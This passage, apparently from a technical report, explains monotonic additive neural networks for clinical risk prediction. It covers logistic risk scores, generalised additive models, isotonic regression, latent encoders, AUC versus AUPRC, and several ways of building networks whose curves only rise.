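# Monotonic additive neural networks for interpretable risk prediction

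## Risk scores, additive models and latent dimensions

A monotonic additive neural network is a statistical model that predicts the risk of an event, such as death in hospital, by adding up one-variable curves, each of which can only rise or only fall. Researchers build such models because a clinician can inspect each curve separately, and because the constraint rules out implausible shapes, such as a risk that drops as kidney function worsens. The input to a curve may be a measured quantity, such as age or blood pressure, or a latent dimension, which is a number that another neural network computes from the whole patient record. These models descend from regression methods much older than neural networks. The oldest of those methods, the clinical risk score, already has many of the features that make the newer models easy or hard to read.

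### A risk score in log-odds

Most clinical risk scores come from logistic regression. The model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient, adds the products to a constant, and treats the total as the log-odds of the event, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the event. The total can take any value, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the model needs a fixed function, called the link function, to connect the two scales. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* (Sidebotham and Jones, 2026) explains that the standard link function for yes-or-no outcomes is the logit, which converts a probability to its log-odds.

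The mortality model in *A Calculator for COVID-19 Severity Prediction Based on Patient Risk Factors* can serve as an example. Its constant is −11.227. Each year of age adds 0.0996, being female subtracts 0.692, and a kidney filtration rate between 30 and 44 (90 or more is normal) adds 1.131. Take a 70-year-old woman with kidneys in that band, for whom the remaining terms of the model come to zero:

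−11.227 + 70 × 0.0996 − 0.692 + 1.131 ≈ −3.82

Log-odds of −3.82 correspond to a risk of about 2.1%. With normal kidneys her total would be −4.95 and her risk about 0.7%.

Contributions add up only on the log-odds scale. The kidney term multiplies every patient's odds by e^1.131, or about 3.1, but the change in probability depends on the patient's risk before the term is added. For a 90-year-old man, it raises the risk from about 9% to about 24%, an increase of 15 percentage points, compared with less than two for the woman.

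An input's coefficient or curve also depends on which other inputs are in the model. Sidebotham and Jones simulated 400 patients on a heart-lung support machine after cardiac surgery, and made chronic kidney disease more common among the older patients. When kidney disease was the only input, it multiplied the odds of death by 2.03. Adding age, sex and the reason for treatment lowered this factor to 1.42, because age had accounted for part of the difference.

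### From straight lines to curves

Logistic regression assumes that the step from 40 to 41 years changes the log-odds as much as the step from 80 to 81. The COVID-19 model avoids this assumption for some inputs by cutting them into bands. The contributions for kidney function rise from 0 in the healthiest band through 0.25, 0.69 and 1.13 to 1.93 in the worst. The contributions for body-mass index are roughly U-shaped, at 0.78 for underweight patients, 0 for normal weight, −0.02 and 0.08 for the next two bands, and 0.67 for the most obese. These shapes are informative, but someone had to choose the cut-points by hand.

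Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, proposed letting the data determine the shape. Their generalised additive model (GAM) replaces every product of coefficient and input by a curve:

g(E[y | x]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y | x] is the expected outcome for a patient with inputs x. For a yes-or-no event, this is the probability that the event occurs. The function g is the link, b is a constant, and each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that depends on only one input. Logistic regression is the special case in which g is the logit and every curve is a straight line. Models of other outcomes use other links, such as the logarithm for counts, and some models of rare events use the complementary log-log link instead of the logit.

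Hastie and Tibshirani give a practical reason for modeling risk as a sum of separate curves, one per input, rather than as an unrestricted function of all the inputs together. A flexible estimate of risk at some point averages the outcomes of similar patients. With many inputs, hardly any patients resemble one another on all of them at once, but many do on any single input. However, a sum of separate curves cannot express an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another, unless the analyst adds a term for it.

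Their example used 306 women who had breast cancer surgery at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970, with five-year survival as the outcome and age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes as inputs. Replacing the three straight lines with curves reduced the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 328.75 to about 308, using four or five more effective parameters. The curve for lymph nodes closely followed a logarithm, so the first few affected nodes mattered more than the same number of further ones. Backfitting, the fitting procedure, estimates one curve at a time. It subtracts the current estimates of all the other curves from the outcome, fits the remaining curve to what is left, and moves on to the next input, repeating the cycle until the fit stops improving.

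### Why the curves need centring

Adding 0.5 to every value of the age curve and subtracting 0.5 from every value of the kidney curve leaves each patient's total unchanged, so both versions fit any data equally well. The height of a curve can therefore be interpreted only under a convention that fixes it. Hastie and Tibshirani require each curve to average zero over the patients, which leaves the overall level of risk to the constant b. A value of 0.4 at age 75 then means that this age adds 0.4 to the log-odds relative to the average contribution of age among the patients. Mammen and Yu (2007), in *Additive isotone regression*, instead require each curve to average zero over the range of the input, regardless of how many patients fall in each part of it. Switching between the conventions only shifts a curve up or down, so the difference between any two points on it stays the same.

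Centring does not remove every ambiguity. Hastie and Tibshirani warn that when inputs depend on one another, several different sets of curves can produce the same fitted risks. Mammen and Yu describe an extreme case. If two laboratory tests rank all patients in exactly the same order, the model can assign the whole effect to either test, or split it between them in any proportion, without changing its predictions. This is harmless for prediction but a serious problem for a reader who wants to know what each test contributes, and it arises even though the inputs have clear meanings.

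### Monotone curves and isotonic regression

A function f is monotone increasing if f(a) ≤ f(b) whenever a ≤ b, so it can stay level but never fall. It is monotone decreasing if f(a) ≥ f(b) whenever a ≤ b. The usual link functions are strictly increasing, so if raising one input never lowers the score while the other inputs stay fixed, it never lowers the predicted probability either.

Isotonic regression finds the monotone function closest to the data, usually in the sense of least squares, and assumes nothing else about the shape. The standard method, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, goes through the observations in order of the input and averages neighbouring values that violate monotonicity. If four equally large groups of patients, ordered by age, had event rates of 10%, 30%, 20% and 40%, the algorithm would merge the two middle groups and return 10%, 25%, 25% and 40%. In the COVID-19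 model, the contributions for zero, one, two and three vaccine doses are 0, −0.08, −0.07 and −1.50. Two doses look very slightly worse than one, but the difference is well within the statistical uncertainty. A fit that did not allow risk to rise with each dose would give one and two doses the same contribution. The same method would badly distort the U-shaped curve for body-mass index, since no monotone function can follow it.

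Bacchetti combined isotonic regression with the additive model in 1989. The resulting method, additive isotonic regression, is the direct statistical predecessor of the neural networks in this report. His algorithm is a form of backfitting that finds the best monotone curve for each input in turn, given the other curves, and repeats until the fit converges. The fitted curves are step functions, which are useful for finding cut-points but less suitable when risk is expected to change smoothly. *Additive isotonic regression models in epidemiology* (2000) applied the method to studies with two or more risk factors, with versions for disease counts and case-control data.

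Mammen and Yu proved that, in large samples, such a method estimates each curve about as accurately as if all the others were already known. The proof requires strictly monotone curves and patients spread over every combination of input values, so it excludes the case of two tests that rank everyone identically. Strong correlation weakens the second condition by making some combinations rare. In their simulations with two inputs, the error was within about 10% of the ideal when the inputs were uncorrelated. With a correlation of −0.9, it was about 45% larger than the ideal with 200 observations and still about 21% larger with 800. A correlation of 0.9 increased the error much less.

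The asymmetry arises because monotonicity limits how much two curves can change while offsetting each other only when their inputs rise together. If one input rises exactly as the other falls, both curves can be made steeper without changing any patient's score, and both remain increasing. If the inputs rise together, making one curve steeper means making the other flatter, which can continue only until the flatter curve would start to decrease.

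Xiu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Disentanglement for Rare Event Modeling*, note that the older fitting algorithms need computationally intensive iterations and do not scale to large datasets. A neural additive model can avoid these problems by using a small network for each shape function and training all of them together. A suitable design can make each network monotone. Joint training also allows the inputs to the shape functions to come from another network.

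### Encoders and latent dimensions

A hospital record may hold hundreds of entries per patient, such as laboratory values, diagnoses, drugs and vital signs. An encoder is a neural network that takes all of these entries and returns a short list of numbers, perhaps ten. Each position in the list is a latent dimension, which has no assigned name or unit. Its value for a given patient might combine age, creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) and heart rate, in proportions that the network learns during training and that may vary between regions of the data.

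An autoencoder trains the encoder together with a second network, the decoder, which tries to rebuild the original record from the short list. The variational autoencoder adds probability to this arrangement. Its encoder returns a distribution over latent values for each patient instead of a single point, typically a centre and a spread for every dimension, so that the model can represent a patient whose position is uncertain. The designer also chooses a prior, a distribution that the latent values should follow before anyone looks at a particular patient, most often a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training then maximises, on average over patients, the quantity

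E[log p(v | z)] − KL(q(z | v) ‖ p(z))

where v is the patient's data, z the latent values, q(z | v) the encoder's distribution and p(z) the prior. The first term rewards latent values from which the decoder can rebuild the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and it acts as a penalty. For one dimension with a bell-shaped distribution of mean μ and standard deviation σ, against the usual prior, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A patient placed at μ = 0 with σ = 1 costs nothing. One placed precisely and far out, at μ = 2 with σ = 0.5, costs about 2.3, and the model pays that price only if the placement improves the rest of the objective by more.

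Xiu and colleagues modified this approach to predict rare clinical events. They stopped reconstructing the record, kept the penalty with an adjustable weight, and trained the latent values to predict the outcome through a sum of monotone curves. This makes sense for prediction, but it means that only the outcome and the prior shape the latent values, which need not preserve anything else about the patient.

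### Two meanings of "disentangled"

"Disentanglement" in the title of Xiu and colleagues' paper refers to what they call effect disentanglement, in which each latent dimension makes its own additive contribution to the event, so that a separate curve describes each one. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word more often means factor disentanglement, in which each latent dimension corresponds to one real underlying factor, such as kidney impairment or inflammation. An additive head, the final part of the network that sums the curves, guarantees effect disentanglement by construction but does not help achieve factor disentanglement.

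A small example shows the gap. Suppose that two real factors drive a patient's risk, kidney impairment k and inflammation i, and that the true log-odds, apart from a constant, are 3k + i. Suppose the encoder has learned the latent dimensions z₁ = k + i and z₂ = k − i. Then

2z₁ + z₂ = 2(k + i) + (k − i) = 3k + i

The model is additive, both of its curves rise, and it predicts every patient's risk perfectly, but neither dimension is kidney impairment or inflammation. If a patient with k = 1 goes from i = 0 to i = 1, the contribution of z₁ rises from 2 to 4 and that of z₂ falls from 1 to 0. Someone looking only at the second curve would conclude that the patient's risk fell as inflammation increased. Outcome data cannot reveal the problem, because a model built directly on k and i would make identical predictions. Identifiability is the question of whether the data and the model's assumptions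 determine a single set of latent dimensions or leave several equally good ones.

### Measuring accuracy when events are rare

Studies usually compare risk models by their AUC and AUPRC. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The curve plots sensitivity, the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, against the share of event-free patients whom it flags, at every possible threshold. The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision, the share of flagged patients who have the event, against recall, another name for sensitivity. Many studies report average precision, a close approximation to the AUPRC.

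Average precision falls when events are rare, but the AUC does not. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two cohorts in which a model has identical discrimination, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96% (it wrongly flags 4% of event-free patients). Of every 100 flagged patients, 94 are true cases when half the cohort has the event, but fewer than 48 are when 5% has it. Average precision falls from 0.918 to 0.463, while the AUC stays the same. At a 3% event rate, close to the mortality in the COVID-19 cohort that Xiu and colleagues studied, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that only about one in three flagged patients is a true case.

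A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the event rate. In *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), its expected average precision was 0.512 in a balanced set and 0.011 in a set with 1% events. An AUPRC of 0.3 may therefore be excellent at a hospital where events are rare but worthless at one where they are common, so AUPRCs are mainly useful for comparing models on the same patients.

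Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the classic case for precision and recall when events are rare. They argued that readers who see a high specificity easily overlook how many false alarms it still allows when almost nobody has the event. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object that the AUPRC ignores patients correctly left unflagged, who matter in medicine, and mixes the model's ranking ability with the event's frequency. They see no grounds for calling the AUC misleading.

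McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, located the difference exactly. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen patient with the event, and FPR(t) the share of event-free patients who score higher. Then

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(no event) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

The AUPRC divides by P(score > t), the share of all patients who score above t, so false alarms near the top of the ranking count for more. Correcting the order of two misranked neighbours raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more near the top. The choice between the two metrics therefore depends on how the scores will be used as well as on how rare the event is. If a response team can visit only the few patients with the highest scores, the AUPRC suits the task because it gives more weight to improvements among those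 patients. If missing a case is the more serious error, the mistakes that matter most are among the low scores, where the AUPRC gives them the least weight. In simulations, McDermott and colleagues also found that selecting models by AUPRC favoured the patient group with more events, and in one set-up this lowered the other group's AUC.

For rare clinical events it is sensible to read both numbers, but neither measures whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, because both depend only on how the predictions are ranked. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave both numbers unchanged, although the predictions would then be dangerously wrong.

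### Feature-level and latent-level models

Additive monotone models differ in the inputs to their curves. A feature-level model applies the curves to measured variables such as age and creatinine, so its score is b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). A latent-level model first encodes the record into latent dimensions, then applies the curves to those, so its score is b + h₁(z₁) + … + hₖ(zₖ). The model of Xiu and colleagues is latent-level, and its final sum of monotone curves is an additive monotone head.

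An additive model over latent dimensions has nearly the same formula as one over measured variables, but the monotone constraint means something different in each. A curve that rises with creatinine is a clinical claim with units, which a nephrologist can dispute, whereas a curve that rises with the latent dimension z₃ describes a quantity that the encoder defined during training. An ordinary encoder can combine the measurements in a patient's record in any way, so the constraint does not apply to the measurements themselves. The predicted risk can rise with every latent dimension and still fall, over some range, as the patient's creatinine increases.

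## How a neural network is made monotone in one input

In an additive monotone model, each shape function is a small network that takes one number and returns one number. The construction is the same whether the input is a creatinine value or a latent dimension. Training an ordinary network can easily produce a curve that rises in some places and falls in others. A designer can either penalize falling stretches during training or build the network so that no choice of weights produces one.

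A method for building rising curves also gives falling ones, because if f rises, then −f(x) and f(−x) both fall. In *MonoNet*, Nguyen, Moreno and colleagues (2023) learn the direction during training by multiplying the input and output of a rising network by factors that can be positive or negative.

### Penalties on falling stretches

A penalty adds a term to the training objective, such as λ times the average of max(0, −f′(xᵢ))² over the training patients, where f′ is the slope of the curve and λ sets the penalty's strength. The term is zero wherever the curve rises. *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2018) describes Sill and Abu-Mostafa's 1996 penalty as the first attempt to model monotone functions with neural networks.

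Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that monotonicity penalties usually cover only the training samples, so the constraint carries over poorly to unfamiliar inputs. If no training patient had a creatinine above 4, the penalty would not apply to a dip in predicted risk at 6. The same problem arises in a latent dimension when an encoder gives patients from a new hospital values outside the range it produced in training.

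A designer can train a network and then check whether it is monotone. Igel (2023), in *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, describes a method by Liu and colleagues that trains a network with a penalty, solves an optimisation problem to look for violations, and retrains with a stronger penalty if it finds any. Checking takes a great deal of computation when many inputs interact. It is easy with one input and piecewise-linear activations, because the curve consists of straight segments and the designer only has to check the slope of each. If the check fails, the designer still has to retrain the network, which the constructions below never require.

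### Non-negative weights

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the totals through an activation function. Two common activations are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Neither ever falls. Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = b + v₁σ(w₁x + c₁) + v₂σ(w₂x + c₂)

Its slope is

f′(x) = v₁w₁σ′(w₁x + c₁) + v₂w₂σ′(w₂x + c₂)

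Because σ never decreases, σ′ is never negative. If the four weights are also non-negative, the slope is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so it cannot be negative. The constants b, c₁ and c₂ may have either sign. In a deeper network, the chain rule gives one such product for every path from the input to the output, and the slope is the sum of these products.

The result does not depend on derivatives, so it also holds for ReLU, which has no derivative at zero. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short layer-by-layer proof. For two inputs x₁ ≤ x₂, if every neuron in one layer has an output at x₁ no larger than its output at x₂, the same is true in the next layer, because multiplying by non-negative weights, adding the same constants and applying a non-decreasing activation all preserve that order. Repeating this for each layer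 carries the order through to the output.

Gradient descent is simplest when parameters can take any value, so the designer stores an unrestricted number w and uses exp(w) or w² as the actual weight. A stored value of −2 becomes a weight of 0.135 under the exponential and 4 under squaring. Unlike the exponential, squaring can give a weight of exactly zero, but the gradient is also zero there, so a weight that reaches zero stays there. The absolute value also works, but Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) prefer squaring for the intensive-care model in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* because it is differentiable everywhere, which helps training converge.

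### Convex and bounded activations

Non-negative weights guarantee a rising curve, but the activation determines which rising curves the network can produce. ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, and combining rising convex functions with non-negative weights produces another convex function. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can therefore model a risk that accelerates, but not one that climbs quickly and then levels off. It could not fit the lymph-node effect in Hastie and Tibshirani's breast cancer data, where the first few affected nodes mattered most.

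Sigmoids do not have this limit. A network can approximate a rising curve over an interval by dividing the curve's total height into small steps, with one hidden neuron for each step. A steep sigmoid centred at t is almost 0 below t and almost 1 above it, and its output weight sets the height of the step. All the output weights are positive because a rising curve only steps upwards. Igel cites a theorem by Daniels and Velikova that a positive-weight sigmoid network needs at most as many hidden layers as it has inputs, so one hidden layer is enough for a single input.

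Making all the weights positive slows training. Suppose 128 sigmoid neurons each output 0.5 and feed a neuron in the next layer through weights averaging 0.077 in absolute value, which is typical of a standard random initialisation. With mixed signs, the weighted inputs would largely cancel. With all signs positive, they add up to about 4.9, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.007 instead of its maximum of 0.25. This small slope shrinks the gradients as they pass back through each such layer.

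Sartor and colleagues measured the effect in networks 128 neurons wide, using the target cos(x) + x, a rising curve that repeatedly flattens out. Averaged over 20 random initialisations, the gradient of the sigmoid network was 0.0019 with four layers and 0.00099 with ten. In positive-weight ReLU networks, the gradient instead grew from 3.54 to 3,311. These networks also could not fit the target, because it is not convex.

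Their main theoretical result removes the need for sigmoids. ReLU levels off on the left, and its reflection, −ReLU(−x) = min(0, x), levels off on the right. Chaining the two gives

ReLU(min(0, αx) + 1)

which is 0 for x below −1/α, climbs to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. With a large α this is almost a step, and steps are all that the staircase argument needs. Sartor and colleagues proved that with any number of inputs, a positive-weight network with four layers can match any rising function at any finite set of points, provided that its activations level off on alternating sides.

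Two consecutive layers with non-positive weights and a ReLU between them are equivalent to two layers with non-negative weights and the reflected ReLU between them. The two sign changes cancel, so the output still increases with the input. A four-layer ReLU network with only non-positive weights can approximate every increasing function, whereas one with only non-negative weights cannot. An earlier design by Runje and Shankaranarayana, which *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises, divides each layer's neurons among several activation functions, including a bounded one. The theorem implies that the bounded function is unnecessary.

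For practical use, Sartor and colleagues leave the weights unrestricted and let each weight's sign choose the activation:

output = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. As x increases, σ(x) increases and σ(−x) decreases, so multiplying σ(−x) by a negative weight gives a term that also increases. On the cosine target, this network learned faster than the positive-weight networks and, with 256 neurons per layer, learned nearly as well as an unconstrained network.

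### Integrating a positive network

Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, placed the constraint on the slope instead of the weights. A curve with a positive slope rises, so they let an ordinary network h produce the slope and integrate it:

f(x) = β + ∫₀ˣ h(s) ds

The weights of h can have any sign because only its output has to be positive. Wehenkel and Louppe ensure this with a final activation that is always above zero. Xiu and colleagues, who use the construction for their curves over latent dimensions, apply an exponential instead. The lower limit of the integral is arbitrary, because moving it only changes the constant β.

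The method can approximate any increasing function with a continuous slope, because such a function is the integral of its slope plus a constant, and an ordinary network can approximate that slope as closely as required.

A network's output rarely has an integral that anyone can write down, so the computer has to estimate it from a limited number of points. The function h(s) = exp(0.5s) has a known integral, which makes it a useful test. From 0 to 2 the exact value is 2(e − 1) ≈ 3.437. To estimate it, cut the interval into four bins of width 0.5 and evaluate h at the midpoint of each:

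h(0.25) = 1.133, h(0.75) = 1.455, h(1.25) = 1.868, h(1.75) = 2.399

The four values add up to 6.855, and multiplying by the bin width gives 3.428, an error of about 0.3%.

Wehenkel and Louppe use Clenshaw–Curtis quadrature, which spaces and weights the points to reach high accuracy on smooth functions. In most experiments, they drew the number of points at random between 20 and 100 for each training batch, which discouraged needlessly complicated curves, and used 100 points at test time. They also integrate the gradient directly instead of storing every intermediate step, so training memory does not grow with the number of points.

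### Why the computed integral can fall

The guarantee covers the exact integral, but the model outputs an estimate. When x increases, the bins widen and every sample point moves, so the estimate can miss area that it counted before and decrease. Suppose that h is 0.1 everywhere except between 0.95 and 1.05, where it is 10. With x = 1.6, the four midpoints are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. The third is inside the spike, so the estimate is 0.4 × 10.3 = 4.12. With x = 2, the midpoints are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. None is inside the spike, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The estimate therefore falls from 4.12 to 0.2, although the exact integral rises from 1.15 to 1.19.

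Wehenkel and Louppe warn that the estimate is inaccurate when h is not smooth enough and the points are too few. For some datasets they limited how steep h could be, and they found that fewer than 100 points were enough if its slope stayed below about 1,000.

Drawing the sample points at random adds a second kind of error. Xiu and colleagues divide the range from −5 to the patient's value into 100 equal bins and evaluate h at one random point in each. The estimate is right on average, but a patient scored twice can receive different scores, and two patients with similar values can be ranked in the wrong order. With four random points and h(s) = exp(0.5s), the estimate at x = 2 has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The exact curve rises by 0.28 between x = 2 and x = 2.1, so independent draws would reverse the order of two such patients roughly 8% of the time. With 100 bins starting at −5,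 the standard deviation falls to about 0.007, and patients at 2 and 2.01 would be misordered less than 1% of the time. The error is minor for a smooth h but grows if training makes h jagged.

A fixed grid solves both problems. The computer estimates the area of each bin once, stores the running totals and interpolates between them. Each bin adds a positive amount, so the computed curve never falls, however rough the estimates are.

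### Minimums of maximums

Sill's min-max network of 1997 needs no activation functions. It consists of several groups of straight lines, all with positive slopes. For a given input, the network takes the highest line in each group and then the lowest of these group values:

f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼx − bₖⱼ)

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) explains why the network preserves order. If x₁ ≤ x₂, every line is at least as high at x₂ as at x₁, so each group's maximum is too, and so is the minimum of those maxima.

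Two groups are enough to draw an S-shaped curve. For example, the first group can contain the lines 0.2x and 2x − 1, and the second only 0.2x + 1. The output then follows 0.2x until about x = 0.56, 2x − 1 until about x = 1.11, and 0.2x + 1 after that. Taking the maximum within each group lets the curve steepen, and taking the minimum across groups lets it flatten, so the network avoids the limits of positive-weight ReLU networks. With enough lines, it can approximate any continuous increasing function with a bounded slope on a bounded interval.

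However, training often fails to find a good approximation. At any input, only one line determines the output, and only that line receives a gradient. If a line never determines the output for any training patient, it never changes, and Igel calls it silent. In his experiments, only a small fraction of the lines were active after training, which left a coarse curve with few segments.

Igel's remedy replaces the maximum with a smooth version:

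(1/β) ln(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₙ))

Here a₁ to aₙ are the heights of the lines in a group, and training also sets the sharpness β. The result exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(n)/β, or 0.18 for six lines with β = 10. A mirrored formula replaces the minimum. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that the slope of the smooth version is a weighted average of the slopes of all the lines. Where 0.2x and 2x − 1 cross, for example, the smooth maximum has a slope of 1.1, and training can adjust both lines. The slope is always positive, so the output is still guaranteed to rise with the input.

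With one input, a network of six groups of six lines has only 73 parameters. Igel tested the smooth network on x², √x and a logistic curve between 0 and 1, with 100 noisy training points in each of 21 trials. The network compared favourably with the original min-max network, isotonic regression, boosted decision trees and two other kinds of monotone network.

One advantage of the original version is that its formula can be inverted, so a user can calculate the input at which the curve reaches a given height, such as a contribution of 1 to the log-odds. The smooth version needs a numerical search, but repeatedly halving an interval finds the answer because a strictly rising curve crosses each height at most once.

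### Lattices and splines

A lattice is a table of values on a grid, with interpolation between neighbouring entries. With one input, it is a series of values joined by straight lines, and the curve never falls if each value is at least as large as the one before. The table grows quickly with the number of inputs, because d inputs with L grid points each require Lᵈ entries. Six inputs with ten points each require a million entries.

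A B-spline replaces the straight lines with smooth curves. It adds up overlapping bump-shaped functions h₁, h₂ and so on, each of which is non-zero over only a few neighbouring grid cells:

f(x) = γ₁h₁(x) + γ₂h₂(x) + … + γₙhₙ(x)

The slope of this sum is a combination of non-negative bumps, each multiplied by a positive constant times the difference between two neighbouring coefficients. If the coefficients are in increasing order, every difference is positive, so the curve rises.

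*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) keeps the coefficients in increasing order by computing them from unrestricted parameters ω. The first coefficient is γ₁ = ω₁, and each later one adds a positive amount to the one before, γₖ = γₖ₋₁ + exp(ωₖ). For ω = (−1, 0, −2, 0.5), the increments are 1, 0.135 and 1.649, so the coefficients are −1, 0, 0.135 and 1.784. Any other values of ω also give an increasing sequence, so ordinary gradient descent works without corrections. MonoKAN, an earlier monotone spline network, guarantees a rising curve only for some parameter values, so its training must repeatedly project the parameters back into that region.

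Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the same running sum to predict cardiovascular disease in *Deep Neural Network With a Smooth Monotonic Output Layer*. Their curve rises with time, because the probability that a patient has had an event by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later. To reduce the risk of exploding gradients, they replace the exponential with max(0, ω) plus a tiny positive constant. They also penalise the curvature of the spline, which discourages wiggles that a monotone curve can still have.

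### What still matters with a single input

Much of the research on monotone networks concerns problems that disappear when each network has only one input. Lattices stay small, one hidden layer of sigmoids suffices, and the four-layer theorem allows more depth than the task needs. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that positive-weight ReLU networks cannot approximate the maximum of two inputs. In such networks, raising one input can never weaken the effect of another, whereas in a maximum, an input stops having any effect once the other exceeds it. An additive model gives each input its own network, so it never has to represent a maximum of two inputs.

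Comparisons on standard datasets are also less informative than they look. Sartor and colleagues compared monotone methods on five of these datasets. In one, a loan dataset, only 5 of the 28 inputs carried a monotone constraint, and the neural networks' accuracies all fell between 64.9% and 65.4%. Igel cautions that results on such data reflect the whole architecture and can hide how well the monotone part works.

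With one input, the limit of positive-weight ReLU networks to convex curves still matters, and so does the difficulty of training sigmoids and hard min-max networks. The integral method costs more than the others, since 100 sample points mean 100 evaluations of h for every curve and every patient. In return, h directly gives the slope at each point, which a reader can use to find where risk changes fastest. The constructions also differ in the texture of their curves and in what happens beyond the data:

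| Construction | Form of the curve | Beyond the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-weight sigmoid network | Smooth | Levels off eventually |
| ReLU network with sign-switched activations | Straight segments | Continues in a straight line |
| Integral of a positive network | Smooth | Follows whatever h does there |
| Hard min-max network | Straight segments | Continues in a straight line |
| Smooth min-max network | Smooth | Approaches a straight line |
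| Lattice | Straight segments | Needs a rule from the designer |
| Cubic B-spline | Smooth | Needs a rule from the designer |

The differences in the last column can change a prediction drastically. Suppose all training patients have values between 0 and 2, and a model has learned the slope h(s) = exp(0.5s) there. A new patient has a value of 4. If h keeps the same form above 2, the input's contribution to the score rises from 3.44 at 2 to 12.78 at 4. On the log-odds scale, this multiplies the odds of the event by more than 11,000. A sigmoid network could produce a monotone curve that agrees with this one on every training patient but levels off at 2, and it would give the new patient almost the same contribution as a patient at 2.

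## Monotone curves for measured clinical variables

In a feature-level model, a clinician can say before training whether each curve should rise or fall. The neural models of this kind build on a model with unconstrained curves.

### One network per variable

*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) replaced the splines and decision trees of earlier additive models with neural networks. In a neural additive model (NAM), a separate network computes each shape function, while the constant, the sum and the link function stay the same. The networks share no neurons, so a patient's creatinine can affect the prediction only through the creatinine network. A plot of that network's output against creatinine therefore shows exactly how the model uses creatinine. Agarwal and colleagues note in a footnote that additive models are interpretable only if their input variables are.

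A NAM replaces backfitting with joint training. For each batch of patients, gradient descent adjusts the weights of every network at once, based on the difference between the predicted risks and the outcomes. The designer then centres the curves by Hastie and Tibshirani's convention.

Agarwal and colleagues used two kinds of network. One has three hidden layers of ReLU neurons and tends to draw smooth curves. The other has a single layer of 1,024 units, each of which computes

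a(eʷ(x − c))

where a is a ReLU capped at 1. The exponential makes steep curves easy to learn, since raising w from 3 to 4 raises the slope from about 20 to about 55. In a test with 100 points whose event rates were random, ordinary ReLU networks drew a fairly smooth line, while the exponential units followed the jumps. The authors wanted this ability because intensive-care data contain real jumps, for example in the effect of bilirubin, a marker of liver function.

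Since eʷ is always positive, each of these units can only rise with its input. The whole curve can still fall, because the weights that combine the units may be negative. Keeping those weights non-negative would give a positive-weight monotone network.

A network flexible enough to fit every jump in the data can also fit noise, so training needs strong regularisation. Dropout switches off random neurons, and feature dropout switches off whole curves to keep the model from relying too heavily on one variable. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and an output penalty shrinks each variable's contribution. Agarwal and colleagues also trained up to 100 copies of the model and plotted every copy's curve as a thin line, over shading that shows how many patients have each value. Where the lines spread apart, the data do not determine the curve's shape. The NAM predicted deaths in a public intensive-care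 database with an AUC of 0.830, close to the 0.832 of an unrestricted network.

### Constraining the chosen curves

*Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) adds monotone constraints to neural additive models for credit scoring, where a lender has to justify each decision. The designer lists the variables whose curves must rise, and training penalises any fall in those curves at evenly spaced points across each variable's range, rather than only at the training data. As in Liu and colleagues' method, the designer strengthens the penalty and retrains until no violation remains.

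The additive structure makes this practical because each slope depends on the value of only one variable, so a modest grid can cover the variable's whole range, including stretches with hardly any data. A curve can still dip between two grid points or beyond the last one. Chen and Ye's networks have only two hidden sigmoid neurons each, so a dip between closely spaced points is unlikely, but a larger network would need a finer grid or one of the constructions that guarantee the curve never falls.

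One of Chen and Ye's datasets covers 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan. The default rate rose as the repayment delay grew from zero to three months, but was lower at four, and only 65 clients had longer delays. The unconstrained curve for the latest delay fell after two months. The constrained curve stayed almost level after that point, and its model's AUC was 79.2%, compared with 78.9% without the constraint. Chen and Ye consider the level stretch wrong too, since a client four months behind should be riskier than one two months behind, but a monotone constraint only stops the curve from falling and doesn't make it rise where the data show no increase.

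### Ranking one variable above another

Domain knowledge often concerns two variables at once. For example, a clinician may expect a hospital admission in the past year to add more risk than an admission several years ago. Here, pairwise monotonicity requires that an additional recent admission raises the score at least as much as an additional earlier one.

The weak version makes this comparison only for patients whose two counts are equal. In an additive model, it means that the recent curve is at least as steep as the earlier curve at the same value:

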